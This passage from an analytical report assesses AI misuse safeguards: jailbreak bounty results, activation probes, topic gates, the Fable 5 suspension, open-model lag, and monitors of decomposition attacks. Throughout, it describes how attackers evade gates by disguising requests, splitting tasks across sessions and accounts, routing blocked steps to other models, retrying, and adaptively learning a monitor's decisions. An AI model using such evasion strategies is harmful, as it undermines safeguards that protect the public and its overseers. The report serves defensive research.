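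The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the exchange classifier were as weak as the older pair, red-teamers would have found two or fewer vulnerabilities in it about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The protected models, the questions and the bounty rules also changed between rounds.

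The time needed to find the worst attacks supports the same conclusion. Against the older pair, four strategies got all eight questions answered with half the detail an unguarded model gives, and they took an average of 27 hours each. Only one strategy did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty program managed it against either of the last two systems. Participants spent 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

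However, expert red-teamers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks of the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Bounty results are therefore better evidence of what a determined amateur can do than a well-equipped laboratory.

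### Whether probes close the gap

A probe might help with disguised requests because it reads the main model's own activations. If the main model represents what a disguised request is really about, the probe should be able to detect that without having to interpret the request itself. This advantage would be limited to disguise, because when a user splits up a task, the model may never represent the dangerous goal.

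Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. A probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of the attacks. Probes that read fewer layers did worse, which suggests that the useful signal is spread across the model's layers. If probes detect information that the wording alone doesn't reveal, that would explain why they and text classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

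These results are encouraging, but the attackers had written their attacks against other systems. Someone who could test disguises against the probe itself might find some that succeed much more often than 1.4% of the time. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the probe fired at any point, even after the model had written something useful.

Another reason for doubt is that the probe's training labels came from a text classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4. Where that classifier misread a disguise, the probe may have learned the same mistake. A linear probe also only adds up activations with fixed weights, so it can miss a meaning that the model represents differently when the wording is disguised. This matters a good deal for conditional steering, because systems such as CAST read activations in much the same way to decide when to steer.

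### What disguise costs the user

Disguise usually makes the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with Claude Opus 4, using two attacks that scatter the request and obscure the answer. They tested the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Wording | Score | Share of the advantage over guessing that remained |
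|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.2% | 100% |
| Disguised, attack A | 32.3% | 15% |
| Disguised, attack B | 49.0% | 49% |

One attack destroyed most of the model's usefulness on hard questions, and the other destroyed about half. The researchers were more worried by this difference than reassured by the average, because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that preserve more of the model's usefulness. Neither attack used altered answers that make sense only alongside the prompt, so it is unknown how much usefulness the model would lose with those.

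The grading of the red-teamers' answers could hide a similar loss. Sharma and colleagues' grading instructions call for technical depth and concrete steps, but also allow credit for incomplete answers that make significant progress. A jailbreak needs only half the unguarded model's score to count as a success, so it can succeed while giving the user much less than that model would.

A disguise is worth using only if it gets the user better results than asking openly. Suppose the full model completes 80% of a set of tasks and the fallback model completes 60%. A disguise then has to preserve more than three quarters of the full model's performance to beat the fallback. If losses like those on GPQA carried over, neither attack would do so. If silent steering were used instead and cut success to 30%, a disguise that preserved 49% of the full model's performance would be worth using, because the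 user would complete 39% of the tasks.

A strong fallback model therefore gives users less reason to disguise their requests, but only because it openly gives them a good deal of help. Silent suppression makes disguise more worthwhile, but users have a harder time telling whether it worked, because a poor answer could mean either that the gate fired or that the model misunderstood the question.

No one appears to have published such measurements for Fable 5 or any steered model. Opus 4 dates from 2025, and newer models may lose less when the wording is obscure. However, GPQA questions are short. In a long task with software tools, the user doesn't control all the wording that comes back, such as file contents and error messages. Those often name the subject plainly, which may be part of the reason Fable 5's cyber gate eventually caught nearly every ExploitBench episode.

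### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks of Fable 5 by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that is very unlikely to be harmful but that the gate would normally block. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

The safety margin absorbs minor jailbreaks because most disguises only make a request look somewhat less suspicious. Suppose plainly worded dangerous requests score at least $D$ on the gate's scale, the gate blocks anything above $\theta$, and a disguise lowers the score by $\delta$. A dangerous request gets through only if

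$$\delta > D - \theta$$

The width of the margin is $D - \theta$. If dangerous requests score 0.8 or more and the gate blocks everything above 0.7, a disguise that lowers the score by slightly more than 0.1 can get a dangerous request past it. If the gate blocks everything above 0.3, the same disguise lets through only requests that would have scored between 0.3 and about 0.4, most of them harmless.

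A wide margin protects well against small changes in wording, but much less well when the gate misclassifies the subject entirely. If the classifier treats a disguised request as cookery, the request will score close to zero, and customers wouldn't tolerate a margin wide enough to catch it.

A jailbreak's breadth matters because most serious projects take many steps. Davies reserves the term "universal" for jailbreaks that let users carry out harmful processes needing many interactions with the model, rather than just get one offensive reply. Anthropic similarly says in its draft severity scale that when harm depends on completing several steps, a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them. Someone with only narrow jailbreaks might need to find a new one for each step, and each search produces failed attempts that the developer can notice.

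A technique that works on everything can also help the defender, because the developer has many chances to see it and may need only one example to train a better classifier. Anthropic had such a classifier for the Amazon researchers' technique within about two weeks.

### What testers found in Fable 5

In its launch post, Anthropic said criminals would be motivated to get around the safeguards because they could make money from cyberattacks with a model this capable. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

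Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organizations and internal teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before the release. None had found a universal jailbreak of the cyber safeguards by 12 June 2026. Anthropic repeated on 30 June that no one had found one. It also said that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards before and after the June changes and considered them extraordinarily strong.

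The bug bounty's 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are weaker evidence than they sound. If red-teamers had a constant chance of success per hour, that result would still be compatible with a true rate of about one per 330 hours, which ten people working full time would complete in less than a week. The larger total across all the testers supports a lower rate, but Anthropic gave no exact figure, and hours from amateurs and government specialists aren't equivalent. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and says it aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to develop.

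Outside the official tests, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny posted an apparent bypass within days of the launch. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. The article adds that a screenshot of a forbidden answer may prove little, because a prompt can stop the model from refusing without defeating the separate classifier, which covers only certain subjects.

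An independent test, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), found that both models almost completely resisted fixed forms of obfuscation and that most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

These findings all date from June. Anthropic has since narrowed the biology gate and released two newer versions of the model, but it published no red-teaming hours for the August biology classifier. A gate with a narrower margin could be easier to get past with a modest disguise, even if it tells subjects apart better.

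### The Cisco tests and the 88% figure

A much worse number circulated in July. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported that researchers at Cisco, the networking company, got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, and that success rates across 15 models ranged from 8% to 88%. A reader could easily conclude that some model provides biological weapons information 88% of the time.

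The range matches *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report from May that covers many subjects. It compared single prompts with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can adapt to each reply, using about 2,000 single prompts per model and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks in total. The 88% figure is for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, across all multi-turn attacks combined.

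| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Reasoning halved Grok's multi-turn rate, perhaps because the model could work out where the conversation was heading. Contrary to the general pattern, Amazon's Nova models did better over several turns than on single prompts.

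The tests provide little evidence about topic gates. Conley and Chang aimed to measure the models themselves, without the content filters of a finished product, and did not test Fable 5. Many of the prompts sought hate speech, profanity or specialized advice, which a gate for biology or cybersecurity isn't meant to stop. The researchers also chose some prompts because they were known to work. Most models faced only five multi-turn attacks per subject, far too few for a reliable success rate on biological weapons.

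The figures also don't measure uplift. An attack counted as a success if it met its objective under Cisco's labels, whether or not the user could have found the same material elsewhere. But the figures could understate the risk from a persistent user, because they are rates per attack. Each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success may have been higher.

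Cisco's 88% is not directly comparable with the single high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final classifier system. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, does not compare multi-turn success rates between studies, because the studies differ in their targets, turn limits, judges and stopping rules. Cisco and Anthropic also defined success very differently, since Cisco counted individual attacks while Anthropic required one strategy to work on at least six difficult questions.

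The Cisco results do show that refusals alone can weaken over a conversation, though the effect varies greatly between models. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a test of medical safety, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers at similar rates on the first turn, 34.8% and 31.8%. After four turns with the same automated attacker, GPT-4.1-mini's rate rose to 78.8%, while Claude's fell to 4.1%.

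Cisco concludes that protection has to move outside the model, to guardrails and monitoring. Cisco sells such products, but the argument is reasonable. A separate classifier doesn't take part in the conversation, so an attacker can't persuade it to play a role or reconsider a refusal. If the classifier reads the whole exchange, gradual steering toward a restricted subject also gives it more evidence with every turn. The attacker then has to hide the subject from the classifier throughout the conversation while keeping it intelligible to the main model.

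## Using other models for the blocked part

A user whose request triggers one company's gate can take the request to another model, where that gate doesn't apply. The other model might belong to a rival company that gates different topics, or it might be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a gate.

In the tests by Jones and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues, a weak model planned and assembled the work while the restricted model answered the hard parts. A better gate could stop that, because the hard parts still go to the restricted model. If the gate already blocks the hard parts and the user gets them from another model, a better gate doesn't help, and the result depends on how good the other model is.

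A developer can also train an open model on the answers that the restricted model does give. Anthropic's response to this is the distillation gate described earlier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was trained this way. Lawfare quotes Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, doubting that distillation explains the performance of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

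### What a perfect gate can still prevent

Suppression protects only what the restricted model can do and the best freely available model can't. This limits even a gate that blocks every restricted step. In a hypothetical six-step task, two steps belong to the restricted topic. The restricted model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and users can't check or retry. Without a gate, they would complete 53.1% of tasks. With the gate, they use the restricted model for the four permitted steps and a freely available model for the two blocked ones.

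| Free model's success at each step | Completed with the free model alone | Completed with both models | Prevented by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | 5.9% | 47.2% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| 75% | 17.8% | 36.9% | 16.2% |
| 90% | 53.1% | 53.1% | 0% |

As the free model improves, the gate prevents fewer tasks but blocks as many legitimate users as before. From the first row to the third, the number of false positives per prevented task nearly triples.

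The two middle rows also show about 19 points of misuse uplift, although the gate made no mistakes. All of it comes from the four permitted steps, where the restricted model is better than the free one. A topic gate can't remove that uplift without blocking work outside its topic.

### How far behind open models are

The best open models are about three months behind the best public closed ones in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a combined index of tests and looked up when a public closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

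Other estimates are a little higher. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. The lag has not declined steadily. Raschka's figures for individual releases since 2024 range from 64 to 175 days, and the longest is for Ergo, released on 1 December.

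A steady lag in months can still mean a changing gap in ability. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every $d$ months, and open models are $L$ months behind, then closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

With Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, the gap between closed and open models is a factor of 1.74. If closed models doubled every 3.5 months, the same lag would give a factor of 2.4, and a gate would protect more. Mozilla estimates that open models are doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones, which would shrink the gap if it continued.

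These general figures may understate the lead that a gate protects. Mozilla points out that one popular index scores Fable 5 as customers get it, with fallbacks, so the model behind the gate could be further ahead on restricted subjects. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to public questions.

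For a cyber gate, the gap in hacking ability matters more. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July, compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as models released four months before it. On long simulated attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months before it. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

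One simulated attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it used only a few simulated networks. Still, the restricted model's advantage may last longer on long tasks, where small differences at each step add up.

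At that point, Fable 5's fallback model, Opus 4.8, was also still ahead of the free alternatives. In July, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber work when it was released, but less capable than Opus 4.8.

GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test its safety controls because it considered the model so good at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the leading closed models scored 171. That puts open models six to seven months behind closed ones, though some scores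 rest on only a few tests. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, about five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's results broadly agree with theirs. Epoch's *Open-weight models* also describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

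So even a perfect gate on Mythos Preview's exploit-building would have kept most of that ability out of general circulation for only about five months. Those months were still useful, because Anthropic had given the model to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, as Fasano and colleagues report. AISI also describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. A developer can't add or strengthen a gate on copies of a model that people have already downloaded, because it no longer controls them.

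The delay also depends on what hardware a person can use, because the largest open models need expensive machines. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year or less, so somebody with only a home computer may have to wait longer than the headline gap suggests. People who can rent hardware may find open models cheaper than closed ones. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The difference would pay for more than 40 additional attempts with DeepSeek.

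AISI tested only cyber skills and warned against applying its results to other abilities. A gate on biology or frontier AI development could protect its subject for much longer or much less time than a gate on cyber skills.

### The Amazon report and the suspension

In June, a dispute over whether other models could do the same work led to the suspension of Fable 5. Amazon, which is Anthropic's largest investor and also hosts its models, had researchers test Fable 5. They prompted it past its cyber gate, and it identified several software flaws. In one case, it wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. BitsMinds, summarizing reports by Axios and The Information, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials about the findings on the evening of 11 June.

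The next day, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In a statement that day, it said the government's letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

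Press reports are the main source for the government's reasoning. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials saw export controls as the fastest way to limit possible misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem. The article quotes David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, as hoping that Anthropic would fix the safety issue and return Fable to general release.

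Anthropic then ran other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open model, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers no extra help on those tasks, because they could have got the same help by downloading Kimi K2.7.

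This is good evidence about the flaws in the report, but weaker evidence about the technique. A technique that gets a model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones, which weaker models might miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and involved only routine defensive work. It doesn't say how much guidance it gave the other models, and a model can find a flaw more easily when someone has pointed it to the right code. The government also had to decide before these results existed.

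Even so, Anthropic trained the new classifier described earlier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the remaining answers may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The gain in safety is probably small because flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's tests. The classifier may mainly guard against the possibility that someone could have extended the technique to harder flaws.

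The new classifier also produced more false positives in ordinary coding and debugging. AInauten, a German AI newsletter, reports that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower on the Apex Sway benchmark than it had in June, with the largest losses on tasks about monitoring software systems. Fallbacks are a likely cause, but the comparison doesn't isolate the new classifier's effect.

The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, dedicated staff for joint research,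 and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

Outside critics mostly accepted that the models were powerful but questioned whether restricting them would help. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argued that the capability still existed after the ban, but the government could no longer watch people use it. It added that the ban gave American allies a reason to question their dependence on American AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that gated releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and divert money from fixing weak computer systems.

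*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an unwinnable battle. It describes a hacker of doubtful skill who attacked at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and argues that a model running on the hacker's own computer could now do the same. A gate on the best closed model probably protects very little against ordinary crime of this kind. The argument was weaker for advanced work when Uren made it in June, because the best open models were still well behind. GLM-5.3 has since made it stronger, although a delay of several months can still help defenders who use the time.

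Government policy has a similar gap. The White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed frontier models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If that remains so, regulators will look most closely at closed models, whose owners can still change the safeguards after release.

### Rating a bypass by what it adds

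The dispute over Amazon's report was hard to settle partly because companies and governments had no shared way to rate a jailbreak. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates jailbreaks on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What gets a low score |
|---|---|---|
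| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Help that existing tools or weaker models can give |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack it works on | A technique that works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a discovery kept confidential |

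Reviewers add up the scores and convert the total to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a single output is very dangerous, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

Capability gain is scored first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. The Amazon technique would probably have been rated CJS-0, based on Anthropic's account of it.

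Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If the same jailbreak led a model to the flaw today, the gain would be zero, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

The gap between the gated model and free models can also widen. If a developer puts a stronger model behind the same gate, a bypass that once unlocked nothing new may unlock something that no free model can do. An old CJS-0 rating is therefore a poor reason to leave a bypass open.

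It is also unclear which models belong in the baseline. The draft counts comparable resources that are publicly deployed, and Anthropic's tests of the Amazon report included closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic itself. If two companies' gates leaked equally, each could cite the other's model to rate its own leaks as harmless. Kimi K2.7 is a more convincing comparison because nobody can withdraw the copies people already have or add a gate to them.

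The breadth score could also understate the risk of a jailbreak when a user combines several models. A jailbreak that works on only one kind of step would score low, but if open models can already do the other steps of an attack, that step may be all the attacker still needs from the restricted model.

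## Monitoring across requests and accounts

When a user splits a task, the evidence of its purpose is in how the parts fit together. A stateful monitor can use that evidence if it can identify related requests. The published monitors block requests or raise alerts. A developer could also connect a monitor to a steering vector or a fallback model, but none of the studies described here did so.

### When the whole task is in view

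Decomposition is easiest to defend against when a user sends every part in one conversation. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2026) covers this case with DecomposedHarm, a collection of 4,634 tasks, including agent tasks, image generation and question answering. Each task has a version split into harmless-looking steps. Without a monitor, the split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

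The researchers then tested a kind of defense they called "surprisingly easy," in which a small language model reread the accumulated steps each time a new one arrived. With a carefully written prompt, this monitor had a defense success rate of 93%. It did better than Llama Guard 4 and the reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by half. It also remained effective when attackers mixed in many unrelated tasks.

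Raising the alarm at the right moment is harder. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used a language model to play out 582 harmful and 583 harmless split tasks from DecomposedHarm as full agent sessions. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on the scale used earlier, where guessing gives 0.5. But an alarm is useful only between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. In one session, the agent decides to send a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt ordinary work, and one at message 71 would come too late. All 17 monitor setups were poor at raising the alarm within this window on split tasks.

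The timing of an alarm matters for suppression too, because the user keeps every full-strength answer received before it. Pramod and colleagues allowed alarms on up to 10% of harmless sessions when they measured how many attacks a monitor caught. By comparison, Cunningham and colleagues' weapons classifier flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

### Parts spread over sessions and accounts

A user can easily start a new conversation for each part of a task. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 24 real cyber campaigns described by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others. In 13 of them, investigators had directly observed the attackers using a language model. The researchers split each campaign into 4 to 16 fragments and gave each fragment its own session. They rewrote the fragments until a judge that saw one request at a time accepted them, so the judge's near-chance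 performance on the final set is a result of the design rather than a finding.

Their detectors analyze records of the agent's tool use. They link actions that share, for example, a session, file or web address, then look for groups that resemble an attack. Seven detectors reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.96. F1 is high only if a detector catches most malicious actions and most of its flags are correct.

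These scores would fall sharply in real traffic, where attacks are rare. When Mehta and colleagues tested one campaign at a time against all the harmless activity, the best detector's F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.81, although its accuracy stayed near 95%. Most actions in those tests were harmless, so 95% accuracy implies that the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of them. That is ten times the false-positive rate in the earlier example, where fewer than 6% of flags were right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the harmless sessions, and the detectors may have learned to recognize its style. The detectors need records of completed actions, so they would be more useful to a developer for closing an account than for weakening an answer in time.

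If the attacker also uses several accounts, the monitor has to compare requests across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker could gain this way. A weaker open model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of a set of difficult security exercises with a standard agent setup, but solved 37% to 40% when it could hand parts to GPT-5.2 in separate contexts. At modest false-positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught almost every attack split within one conversation but only about 20% of these distributed attacks.

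Their own monitor gives each request a suspicion score and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It groups requests with similar embeddings, even if they came from different accounts. When a group's accumulated suspicion is high enough, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they form an attack.

| Harmless traffic per unit of attack traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
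|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts helps, but a company would struggle to accept a system that blocks 1.5% of harmless conversations and still misses a third of attacks. Real traffic would also contain far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Six testers with full access to the monitor attacked it for two months and found that changes in vocabulary could scatter related requests over several groups. The researchers then changed the monitor to also check neighboring groups. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of a trick under different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues write that the method doesn't solve distributed misuse.

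*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the service has no account information. Sun, Li and colleagues trained a small model to give similar embeddings to requests that serve the same harmful goal, even when the requests look unrelated. In tests on a mixed stream of requests, TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of harmful goals and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A version of the sequential monitor flagged more than 10% of harmless requests in the same stream, so reading everything in order works much less well when many users' requests are mixed together. Liao and colleagues propose a method similar to TwinGate's for finding related requests from earlier sessions and passing them to a guard model.

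### Two worlds that look the same

These monitors rely on attackers' requests differing from everyone else's. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026), by two of the TwinGate researchers and three others, examines what happens when ordinary users want exactly the same parts as an attacker.

The paper distinguishes the requests that a service can link from the people who combine the answers. A service might link requests by account, payment card or timing. But one attacker may use five unconnected accounts, and a reseller's account may serve a dozen strangers.

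Suppose three accounts each ask for a different part of a program. In one case, a single attacker controls all three and combines the answers on a private computer. In the other, the accounts belong to three students who have never met, and each wants only one part. The requests, accounts, order and timing are identical, so any monitor must act the same way in both cases, even though only the attacker ends up with the complete program.

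A better classifier can't solve this problem, because scores, embeddings and the model's activations are all computed from the requests, so they are also the same in both worlds. Probes may recognize a disguised subject better than text classifiers do, but they are no better at working out who will combine the answers.

The researchers then gave an imaginary defender every advantage except knowledge of who combines the answers. It remembers all traffic, has unlimited computing power and knows exactly which part each request supplies. If the attacker gets one attempt at each part and nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from legitimate ones, the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee across all tasks is

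$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{B}{D}\right)$$

$B$ is the average number of legitimate requests that the defender is willing to block. $D$ is the number of legitimate requests for the part of each harmful task that legitimate users request least often, summed over all tasks. The defender's best plan is to block these parts for everyone, either some of the time or always.

The researchers' data contained 11,393 legitimate requests for parts of 91 tasks, and $D$ was 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of the legitimate requests. Blocking at most 1% of them, or about 114, would lower attack success only to 94%.

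### Familiar users and repeated attempts

The formula assumes that legitimate requests come from accounts as unfamiliar as the attacker's. If the same companies ask for a part every week and the attacker uses a new account, the monitor can allow familiar accounts and block new ones. A legitimate company may have its first request blocked, but that becomes a small share of its requests as it keeps coming back. In the researchers' data, this approach stopped every attack while blocking about 0.8% of legitimate requests.

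Real traffic probably lies between these extremes. With randomly generated groupings and a 1% limit on wrongful blocks, the median attack success rate was 80%, and nine in ten results fell between 36% and 91%. Public data don't show which grouping is realistic, so the results can't predict how a particular company's monitor would perform.

Even with familiar users, the advantage disappears if attackers can try again. If a defense releases a part with probability $a$ on each independent attempt, the chance of getting it within $R$ attempts is

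$$1-(1-a)^R$$

A part with a 30% chance of getting through on each attempt has an 83% chance of getting through at least once in five attempts. In the favorable case with familiar accounts and a 1% limit, the attack success rate rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

Part of this increase comes from how the researchers count wrongful blocks. Legitimate users retry too, and each failed attempt counts against the 1% allowance. If each legitimate user is instead counted once, and only when all their attempts fail, the best possible tradeoff doesn't depend on the number of retries. Retrying gets an attacker past a defense that sometimes allows each part, but not past one that always blocks a necessary part. A defense that always blocks a part also blocks every legitimate user who needs it.

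An attacker can also learn from each of the monitor's decisions without understanding how the monitor works. The researchers simulated 3,072 settings in which the attacker could vary wording, timing and identity. A fixed strategy had a median success rate of 47.2%. Thompson sampling, a standard method that tries several options and increasingly picks the ones that have worked, reached 99.4% using only whether each request was allowed or blocked. The defender learns much less, because a block doesn't show whether the request came from an attacker or a student.

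The simulation assumes that the defense stays the same and that each attempt starts with a clean record. A real developer could notice a run of blocked requests and change the gate. Silent weakening would also give the attacker a less clear signal than a block.

### Ten policies under realistic limits

To test actual defenses, the researchers wrote 500 programming tasks with unauthorized security purposes and ran them only in a closed test environment. They kept tasks that two commercial models refused outright and that the attacker's local model could not complete alone. Each part also had to work when requested separately. Of the 491 tasks in the main run, 262 qualified, and 91 of those had enough legitimate requests for every part. The 229 that didn't qualify failed because some parts didn't work or didn't fit together, even without a monitor interfering. The success rates below therefore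 apply only to tasks that can be split.

The ten policies were no defense, eight practical defenses, and one defense that uses exact information about which part each request supplies. An acceptable policy could block at most 1% of legitimate requests for the same parts and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The table gives results for kinds of task not used to develop the defenses, with one attempt per part.

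| Policy | Split tasks completed | Legitimate requests for the same parts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% |
| Best practical defense within both limits | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Exact knowledge, one record for all traffic | 0% | 25.5% |
| Exact knowledge, a separate record for each linked group | 100% | 0% |

On more familiar kinds of task, the best acceptable defense did slightly better, letting through 97.6%. Under favorable conditions, two simple defenses held attack success to 0% and 9% on the first attempt, but both rates rose to about 99% after one retry. A company that tested only first attempts could badly overestimate its protection.

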